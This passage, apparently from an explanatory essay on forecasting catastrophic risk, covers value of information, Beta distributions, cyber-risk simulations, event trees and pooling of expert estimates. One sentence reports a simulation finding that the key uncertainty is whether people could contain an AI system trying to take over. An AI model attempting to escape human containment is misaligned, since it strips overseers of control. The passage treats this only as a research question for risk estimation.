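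A distribution does add information if it is clear what the different probabilities depend on. Bates gave the example of a house in a neighbourhood where one bad electrician wired some of the houses. If he wired this one, it has a 50 per cent chance of burning down each year, and if he didn't, the chance is 1 per cent. The two probabilities depend on a fact the owner could find out.

Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that he did the wiring, so that the overall risk is 10.8 per cent. A fire would cost $200,000, and rewiring the house would cost $25,000 and reduce the risk to 1 per cent. If she considers only the next year, the owner should leave the wiring alone, because her expected loss is $21,600 if she does nothing and $27,000 if she rewires. But if an inspector could tell her who did the work, she would rewire only a badly wired house, and her expected loss would fall to $7,000. The inspection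 is therefore worth up to $14,600 to her. If every house had the same 10.8 per cent risk, whoever wired it, the inspection would be worth nothing. The probability of a fire is the same in both cases, so she needs to know the distribution to decide whether to pay for an inspection.

Bates drew a similar conclusion about AI, recommending that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. The simulation suggested that the most useful question was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. But the survey may not have measured the right kind of spread. As one commenter pointed out, someone who thinks our survival depends on a coin flip in 2040 will answer 50 per cent, and so will someone who thinks that making AI safe is equally likely to be very easy (a 99 per cent chance of survival) or very hard (a 1 per cent chance). The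 second person could learn a great deal from research now, but the first could learn nothing. If respondents give only one number per question, their answers can't distinguish these views, and a simulation based on those answers will show no uncertainty in either case.

A better way to estimate the value of research would be to ask people what they might learn in the next few years and how much it would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants did this, and even their best question was expected to settle very little. That suggests a wide distribution doesn't guarantee that people can get useful information.

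The width of a distribution also shows how firmly someone holds a credence. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a forecast into a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but the second is much wider. If the same unknown probability governed a series of events and the first one happened, the mean of the narrow distribution would rise only to 0.61, and the mean of the wide one to 0.67.

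No single outcome can show which width was right. Dai and colleagues prove that the logarithmic score for one event depends only on the mean, so two forecasters with the same mean but different widths would get the same score whatever happened. They trained their program to estimate width from disagreement among human forecasters on Metaculus and price movements on Polymarket. Its widths predicted the size of forecasting errors better than the confidence that language models stated in words. Researchers could establish this because they had thousands of resolved questions, but nobody can check the mean or the width of a forecast for a single possible extinction.

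### Simulating cyberattacks, one expert at a time

Companies already simulate their losses from cyberattacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the FAIR framework, which uses Monte Carlo simulation to express cyber risk as an expected yearly financial loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to attackers who use AI. Its models concern economic damage, not extinction, but they have much the same structure as Carlsmith's estimate and handle dependence more carefully than Bates's simulation did.

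Murray and colleagues built nine models, for scenarios ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that steal secrets. In each one, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage of the attack, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting its files. They took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and included a stage only if failing at it would ruin the attack. They added an "or" gate where an attacker could use any of several techniques at one stage.

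Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for a ransomware attack on a small business. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They did this for five levels of AI ability, which the researchers defined by the hardest task that an AI system could complete on a standard test. Superforecasters then led a discussion of the answers, and the experts revised them. Each expert made about 50 estimates per round, even for this single scenario.

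The researchers fitted a distribution to each set of answers instead of multiplying the best guesses. They cite research showing that people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can be far from the mean when a distribution is skewed. Multiplying several most likely values doesn't give the most likely value of their product, or any other useful average.

Their models allow for dependence in three ways. Experts judged each stage assuming the attacker had passed the previous one. They also judged it for a stated level of AI ability, which is a shared cause because a more capable system would help with many stages at once. Finally, in each round of the simulation, the program picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions. This kept a pessimist's high numbers for different stages together, whereas Bates's method would have separated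 them.

The first of these measures has a possible gap. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous stage alone is enough, because an attack that fails at any stage is over. This works if experts take "the attacker passed stage four" to mean that the attacker also passed stages one to three, and consider everything this implies. If they consider only the latest success, they will miss some of the dependence. For the six safeguards, updating on only the most recent failure would give 0.5 × 0.82<sup>5</sup>, or 18.5 per cent, whereas ignoring dependence gives 1.6 per cent and the true figure is 26.6 per cent.

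Asking human experts about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these gaps, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total damage was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

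In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, it fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found a second cause in the shape of the distributions. Their starting estimates, for a world without AI, had long upper tails, meaning a small chance of very large values. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetric distributions, which cut off the tail and lowered the mean even where they predicted that AI would make little difference.

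The human experts' distributions had the opposite shape, with a mean for total damage above the middle half of the simulated results. A reader who looked only at typical outcomes would therefore have missed much of the expected harm. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They publish them mainly so that other experts can find the stage or quantity they disagree with.

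## Combining several estimates and several paths

Experts who disagree with a model may be thinking of another path to the catastrophe, or of a cause that affects several stages at once. Multiplying probabilities along a single path can't account for either, but an *event tree* can. The analyst starts with one uncertain fact, draws a branch for each way it could turn out, and branches again at every later stage. Each branch has a probability conditional on everything before it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each route that ends in the catastrophe, then adds the results.

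Suppose that a catastrophic pandemic could start with a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack, and that weak biosecurity would make every stage of both paths more likely.

| | Weak biosecurity (20% chance) | Strong biosecurity (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen escapes from a laboratory | 50% | 5% |
| Attackers release a pathogen | 20% | 2% |
| Nobody contains the outbreak that follows | 40% | 5% |

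If biosecurity is weak, the accident path has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, and the attack path 8 per cent. Either is enough, so the formula for disjunctive paths gives 26.4 per cent. If biosecurity is strong, the same steps give 0.35 per cent. The total is

0.2 × 0.264 + 0.8 × 0.0035 = 5.6 per cent.

An analyst who ignored the shared cause would use the row averages of 14, 5.6 and 12 per cent. She would get 2.3 per cent for the two paths together, or 1.7 per cent if she also left out attacks.

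A *Bayesian network* holds the same information more compactly. It is a diagram with one node for each uncertain fact and arrows from causes to their direct effects. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, known as its parents, and the probability of any complete scenario is

P(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = ∏ P(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | parents of *x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

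A full tree for ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,023 probabilities, but a network in which no fact has more than two direct causes needs at most 40.

The analyst can also use a network to reason backwards. If we learn that a pathogen has escaped from a laboratory, the chance that biosecurity is weak rises from 20 to 71 per cent, which in turn raises the chance of an attack from 5.6 to 15 per cent, although the accident doesn't cause the attack.

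However, leaving out an arrow means assuming that one event doesn't directly affect another. The example has no arrow from accidents to attacks, but an accident might show terrorists what works, or frighten governments into improving security. The tables also need numbers. For geopolitics, *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) cites a tournament with over 9,000 participants and hundreds of questions, but for existential risks, people have to fill in the tables by judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how the short-run questions in its study of AI risk are correlated, or how participants would react to learning several of the answers together.

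### Averaging estimates that are far apart

Different people will put different numbers into the same tree. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 30 per cent. Their arithmetic mean is 10.4 per cent. In symbols, the geometric mean of odds that Bates used is

pooled odds = (*o*<sub>1</sub> × *o*<sub>2</sub> × … × *o*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Here that gives odds of about 1 to 61, or 1.6 per cent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the two methods *linear* and *logarithmic pooling*, and points out that the second is the same as averaging the log-odds.

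The arithmetic mean is right when the estimates come from rival models, exactly one of which is correct. If the models have probabilities *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on of being the correct one, the probability of the catastrophe is

*w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*p*<sub>*n*</sub>.

One surveyor gives a holiday house a 50 per cent chance of collapsing tonight, and another gives it one in ten trillion. A guest who thinks the two surveyors are equally likely to be right should put the chance at 25 per cent and stay elsewhere. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 3 million, which would make the house seem safe.

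The geometric mean can be better than the arithmetic mean when forecasters have different pieces of information. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it a probability of 0.04 per cent and the other two 49.98 per cent each. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have almost ruled out two beds, but the arithmetic mean still gives the third only 49.98 per cent. Logarithmic pooling gives it 95 per cent. If the beds were equally likely at the start, someone who had made both checks would be 99.8 per cent sure of the third. Pooling gives a lower figure because averaging the log-odds gives each check half its proper weight.

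Both means can react badly to a single unusual answer.

| Three answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 4.3% | 1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 0.16% | 1% |
| 0%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 0% | 1% |

The highest answer accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic mean, so the other two forecasters could lower theirs a thousandfold without much effect. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, even if 99 other people say 30 per cent. Some XPT participants did answer zero. An analyst could replace each zero with a small number, but the result would depend on the number she chose. If a fourth forecaster answers zero, replacing it with one in a million gives a geometric mean of 0.14 per cent, and replacing it with one in a billion gives 0.03 per cent. The median avoids both problems, but it ignores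 how far apart the answers are.

Geometric pooling has another flaw when there are several paths. Suppose one forecaster gives 10 per cent to extinction from AI and 0.1 per cent to extinction from a pandemic, and another gives the same numbers the other way round. If the two outcomes exclude each other, both forecasters put the total risk at 10.1 per cent. Pooling their estimates separately for each path gives just over 1 per cent per path, or 2.1 per cent in total, which is about a fifth of the total they agree on. Taking the arithmetic mean for each path keeps the total at 10.1 per cent.

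*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean more generally, including for someone who has asked two experts and doesn't know which to trust. If the experts say 1 and 10 per cent, the arithmetic mean is 5.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 per cent. The choice matters much less when the estimates are close. Four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war ranged from 0.39 to 2.21 per cent, and for these the arithmetic mean is 1.1 per cent and the geometric mean gives 0.84 per cent.

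For AI risk, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. The concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study still disagreed after discussing each other's arguments, partly because the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Their disagreement seems to come more from using rival models than from having seen different evidence.

### Pooled forecasts of questions with known answers

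Researchers have compared these methods on ordinary forecasting questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method based on log-odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts. The method did better than several common alternatives. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner, 2014) reports that correcting each person's forecasts for miscalibration and then averaging the log-odds improved the Brier score by 26.7 per cent over simple averaging.

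A comparison on 899 resolved Metaculus questions gave a similar ranking. Lower scores are better, and recent forecasts counted for more.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |

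*Extremizing* means pushing a pooled forecast further from 50 per cent by multiplying its log-odds by a constant *a*, the same correction that many builders of AI forecasters use. In terms of probabilities,

*t*(*p*) = *p*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*a*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*a*</sup>).

Extremizing removes most of the difference between the two means. The geometric mean may therefore have done better mainly because it gives more extreme answers and the community's forecasts used to be too cautious. Giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of mean. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.410 on the logarithmic rule, worse than the weighted arithmetic mean.

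*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why extremizing can help. The first reason is that random errors pull the arithmetic mean towards the middle. If the best possible forecast is 90 per cent, a person can overshoot it by at most 10 points but undershoot it by up to 90. The median doesn't have this problem. The second reason applies to the median too. Forecasters know they lack some of the relevant information, so they keep their forecasts closer to 50 per cent. If ten people say 60 per cent for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons should be more confident than any of them.

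On about 80 questions from a geopolitical tournament, the best value of *a* for the arithmetic mean was 2.43 among self-described experts and 3.08 among everyone else. For the median, the best values were 1.78 and 2.34. Extremizing greatly improved the experts' mean, cutting its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. But Baron and colleagues have seen cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

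Applying these constants to small probabilities is risky. A median of 1 per cent becomes 1 in 3,600 if *a* is 1.78 and 1 in 47,000 if it is 2.34. These results differ by a factor of 13, although the two values of *a* differ only because one group rated itself more expert.

The direction of the correction can be wrong too. The formula assumes that forecasters hold back towards 50 per cent, but people who think about extinction may start from a much lower number. Suppose they all start at 1 in 10,000, and their separate evidence raises the pooled forecast to 1 per cent. With an *a* of 1.5, pushing that forecast away from 50 per cent lowers it to 0.1 per cent, while pushing it away from 1 in 10,000 raises it to 9.2 per cent. On the Metaculus questions, using the share that came true, 36 per cent, as the starting point improved the logarithmic score from 0.351 to 0.340, although nobody could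 have known that share exactly in advance.

None of this evidence covers very small probabilities. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes 166 tournament questions on which experts gave probabilities to two decimal places, so they could not choose anything between 0 and 1 per cent. The Metaculus comparison used whole percentages from 1 to 99. These results are a reason to prefer one method for forecasts about elections and wars, but they can't show how to pool an estimate of 1 in 1,000 with an estimate of 1 in a million.

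### Forecasts that reveal more together

Sometimes every average of two forecasts is wrong, even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters, which is easiest to follow over 90 days. The first forecaster gives rain a 1 in 3 chance on each of the first 60 days and a 2 in 3 chance on each of the last 30. The second gives it a 2 in 3 chance on each of the first 30 days and a 1 in 3 chance on each of the last 60. Since both are calibrated, it rained on 20 of the first 30 days and on only 20 of the first 60. It therefore never rained on days 31 to 60, although both forecasters, and so any average of them, gave rain a 1 in 3 chance on each of those days.

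The second forecaster said 2 in 3 on each of the first 30 days, so it must have rained on 20 of them. The first forecaster said 1 in 3 on 60 days, including those 30, and it rained on only 20 of the 60. It therefore never rained in the middle 30 days, when both forecasters said 1 in 3 and any average of their answers would also have been 1 in 3.

Several sets of probabilities usually fit the forecasters' calibration, so Guo and colleagues choose the plan with the best guaranteed payoff across all of them. If the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, this robust plan's guaranteed payoff is at least as good as that of following the best single forecaster. It can't beat the expected payoff of someone who knows how the forecasters' information is related. In one of the paper's examples, the robust plan earns 1.64 a day, the same as following the better forecaster alone, while the fully informed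 plan earns 1.67.

The method requires forecasters who are known to be calibrated and many days of forecasts to show how often each combination occurs, but forecasts of a single catastrophe provide neither.

### Setting a product beside a direct forecast

A person who estimates the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also estimate it directly. She should make the direct estimate before she calculates the product, so that the product doesn't influence it. Both estimates must have the same deadline and cover the same routes to the outcome.

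Suppose an analyst of the pandemic example considers only laboratory accidents. She multiplies 14 per cent for an escape by 12 per cent for a failure to contain it, and gets 1.7 per cent. Her direct forecast for a catastrophic pandemic is about 5.5 per cent. Two more questions can help to explain the gap:

1. How likely is a catastrophic pandemic *without* a laboratory escape? She says 0.9 per cent, so her list is missing a path.
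2. If a pathogen does escape, how likely is a catastrophic pandemic? She says 1 in 3, because an escape would suggest that biosecurity is weak. Her 12 per cent had ignored this.

Her new total is 0.14 × 0.33 + 0.009, or 5.5 per cent, in line with her direct forecast.

With a longer list, she can find the faulty stage by repeatedly splitting the list in half. For eight stages, she directly estimates the probability that the first four happen, and the probability that the last four happen if the first four have. She compares each estimate with the product of her probabilities for those four stages, then splits the half where the two differ. If only one stage is wrong, three rounds will find it. If both products are too low by a similar factor, she has probably underestimated every stage a little.

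The same check works for a forecast that depends on a single piece of news. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance of some development that would raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent, and without it her estimate would fall to 0.41 per cent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is 1.0. If she had said her estimate would stay at 1 per cent without the development, her answers would imply a risk of 1.5 per cent today.

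*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a way to combine many judges' forecasts of simple and compound events, even when the forecasts contradict each other. A program can make these forecasts consistent, but that doesn't show whether the product of the stage estimates or the direct forecast of the whole outcome was closer to the truth. People misjudge whole outcomes as well as stages, so a mismatch is a reason to recheck both.

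### One number or a range

At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the two is 10 per cent and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7 per cent, but neither figure represents either group's view. Reporting "0.12 to 20 per cent" shows the disagreement, and that range can be enough for a decision.

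Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk by a tenth, and a government will pay up to $1 million for each life it expects to save. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the safeguard would save an expected 960,000 lives at the sceptics' figure and 160 million at the concerned group's. If it costs $100 billion, that is about $104,000 per life at the sceptics' figure and $625 at the concerned group's, so the government should pay for it whichever group is right. One participant on the sceptical side similarly said that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

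If the safeguard costs $20 trillion, the range of estimates no longer settles whether to pay for it. The spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5 per cent, and the arithmetic mean of the estimates is above that threshold while the geometric mean is below it. Even if the government declines to name a probability, its decision to pay or refuse amounts to a judgement about whether the risk is above 2.5 per cent.

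Guo and colleagues plan for the worst case among the probabilities that their forecasters' calibration allows. Nothing comparable limits estimates of extinction, so planning for the worst case there would let the most alarmed forecaster decide the policy, and adding an even more alarmed one could change it.

A report can give the range and let readers choose the weights. If a reader gives the concerned group's figure a weight of *w* and the sceptics' figure the remaining weight, her probability is 0.12 + 19.88*w* per cent. She should support the $20 trillion safeguard if *w* is more than about 12 per cent.
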